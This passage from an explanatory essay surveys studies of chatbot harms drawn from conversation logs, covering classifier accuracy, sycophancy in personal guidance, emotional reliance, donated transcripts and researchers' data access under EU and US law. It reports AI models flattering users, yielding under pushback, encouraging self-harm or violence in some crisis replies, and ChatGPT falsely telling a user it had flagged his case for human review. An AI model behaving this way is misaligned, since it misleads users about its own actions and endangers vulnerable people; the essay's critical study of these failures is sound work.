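A classifier with a strict threshold can do much better than the hypothetical one. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Gemini model scored messages from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10 as signs of suicidal or violent thoughts. Two of the researchers then read every flagged message and confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%), although each kind made up only about two in 10,000 messages. If users wrote half the messages, the false-positive rate for violent thoughts was about 0.03%.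 But a strict threshold also misses more true cases, and researchers can't tell how many by checking only the flagged messages.

### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a different set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations overall.

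Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, perhaps because people give a thumbs-down only to harm they have noticed. A user who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, whereas one who believes in a conspiracy may think the chatbot helped them uncover it. Ratings were also low for actual distortion of value judgements, but this result deserves little weight because the team found no confirmed example to test that classifier on.

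The study can't show that the distortion caused users to give a thumbs-up. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a useful list of phone numbers and ignored the flattery around it. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who talk about their relationships might also rate more generously than people with broken code, but the team found the same pattern across subjects, which makes that explanation less likely. An A/B test comparing replies to similar requests would provide better evidence of causation than more logs.

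User ratings that appear to favour disempowering replies do not necessarily lead to a worse model. Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 answers to each. They then used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select among the answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the average answer. At least on these artificial prompts, the reward model therefore did not show the apparent bias of the raw ratings, but it did not reduce disempowering replies either.

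Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the overall increase was gradual, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, including 400 about failed code and 30 with disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the code failures to 100, the total falls to 700 and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 4.3%, although their number hasn't changed.

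### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers only conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. The filter keeps a few heavy users from dominating the results but hides most of what happens to them. About 38,000 of the remaining conversations, or 6%, were requests for guidance.

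A classifier then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

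The spirituality figure is the hardest to interpret. If someone asks what a tarot card means for their marriage, readers may disagree about whether playing along is sycophantic or polite. Sycophancy is often clearer in conversations about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or interpreted ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because the user wanted it to.

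Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. These figures imply an overall rate of about 10%, slightly more than the 9% reported, so at least one of the numbers is slightly inaccurate. Anthropic thinks pressure makes Claude give in, which fits the experiments where simulated users kept insisting on wrong answers. But pushback is also more likely in long or heated conversations, where Claude may be more sycophantic for other reasons.

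Anthropic used these patterns to create training scenarios for its next models. It then gave the new models parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and asked them to continue the conversations. When giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that much else had changed between the models, so the new training may not be the cause. The test also used only conversations that already contained sycophancy, so it doesn't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary use.

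The classifier was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, and it may miss faults it shares with the models whose conversations it classifies. Staff checked a small number of its classifications by hand, using conversations users had shared through the feedback button. The transcripts also can't show whether users followed the advice, or whom they would have asked instead.

### Heavy users and the pull of voice mode

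*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, analysed over three million conversations without anyone reading them. It looked for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". The study compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, whose behaviour an average across all users would hide, with a random sample of people who used the same feature. Heavy users were those who, on at least one day, had been among the feature's top 1,000 users by number of messages.

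Heavy users showed every sign more often, in some cases more than twice as often, but most showed most signs rarely or never. Among about 6,000 heavy users examined more closely, only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Over time, most heavy users' conversations showed either no change or fewer emotional signs, while a small group showed more. Some of the decline may come from how the researchers picked the group, because any people who joined it on an unusually intense day would tend to have calmer conversations later anyway. For those whose signs increased, Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life had caused the change.

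The team also surveyed 4,076 users. Among the roughly 400 who had enough English conversations to analyse, those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their chats. This is a useful check on the classifiers because it compares them with users' own accounts instead of another reader's opinion. However, the people who answered the pop-up survey may not be typical users.

The study also shows how logs can mislead researchers about causes. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. But the MIT and OpenAI trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation apparently choose voice.

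Long conversations are also more likely to be counted by mistake. If an auditor counts a conversation whenever any one message is flagged, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a harmless conversation has about a 10% chance of being counted if it has ten messages and a 63% chance if it has 100. Heavy users have longer conversations, so they would look more troubled even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis. For the platform data, they ran the classifier on each conversation as a whole.

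### Transcripts that users donate

Outsiders can get conversations without the company's help if users donate them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and offered them $20 to also share their chats, which required installing a browser extension and downloading files. Of these users, 237 donated 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages.

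The main advantage over a company's logs is that the researchers could also question users. Only 11.8% of those surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% described their most-used chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Among donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the classifier labelled as companionship. The paper also reports that only 47.8% of people who hadn't named companionship as their main use had such a conversation. Both figures could be right only if about 86% of donors had named companionship, which is very unlikely given the survey. Either way, a company that relied on users' stated reasons would underestimate how many of them treat its product as a companion.

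Donors with a larger share of companionship sessions reported lower wellbeing, but this doesn't show that the chats were harmful, since unhappy people may seek out companionship. Donors also chose which conversations to share and probably left out the most embarrassing ones. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for who donated, but the model can't recover chats that donors kept back. They also couldn't see whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation during the two years the chats covered.

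*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined logs from 19 donors, chosen because they or their families had reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages showed some sign of sycophancy, but one of the signs was summarising what the user had said, which chatbots often do. The study also had no logs from people who came to no harm, so it can't show whether this rate is unusual.

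The study is much more informative about how a chatbot behaves in a crisis. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of the messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after 10%. It encouraged the user after a third of the messages about violence. One passage gives this figure as 17%, but that appears to be the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence. These percentages come from 69 messages about suicidal thoughts and 82 about violence, all sent by a few people, so they can't be applied to users in general, but even one reply encouraging self-harm or violence would be a serious failure.

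*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, analyses over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the case for human review, and repeated this when he questioned it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

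A count of sycophantic messages would have missed ChatGPT's false promise, which someone had to check with the company. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, it first sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a company can hold evidence of a serious problem without the right people seeing it.

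Outside researchers can also reuse the companies' tools, because Phang and colleagues published the prompts for their emotional classifiers and Sharma and colleagues published the prompts for their disempowerment classifiers. Researchers with donated chats from several products could apply the same definitions to all the chats, which would remove at least one reason the companies' figures aren't comparable.

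### Who controls access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the samples, definitions and dates for the largest studies, and decided what to publish. Both have released findings that reflect badly on their products, which counts in their favour. But outsiders can't rerun the analyses or know what either company has measured but not published. Most companion app companies have published no comparable analysis, though the rates on their apps are probably higher.

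Privacy is an obstacle to opening the logs, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes. Removing names may not hide someone's identity when a conversation describes their job, town and divorce. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers through secure repositories, including borderline cases that could reveal early warning signs. Alternatively, companies could run outside researchers' classifiers on the logs and return only totals, provided that someone independent can check the sample and a set of human labels.

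European law gives some researchers a right to data that companies don't publish. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study systemic risks. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. The right covers only online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot is therefore covered only if the Commission designates it or a service that includes it, and many companion apps are probably too small. The separate provision that the TikTok auditors cited covers data that is already public, so it wouldn't give researchers access to private chats.

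US regulators can demand information, but that doesn't give researchers access to it. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots uses section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, asking among other things how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The answers go to the commission, which must protect trade secrets, and the public may wait years for a report. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its findings until September 2024, long enough for a chatbot company to replace its models several times.
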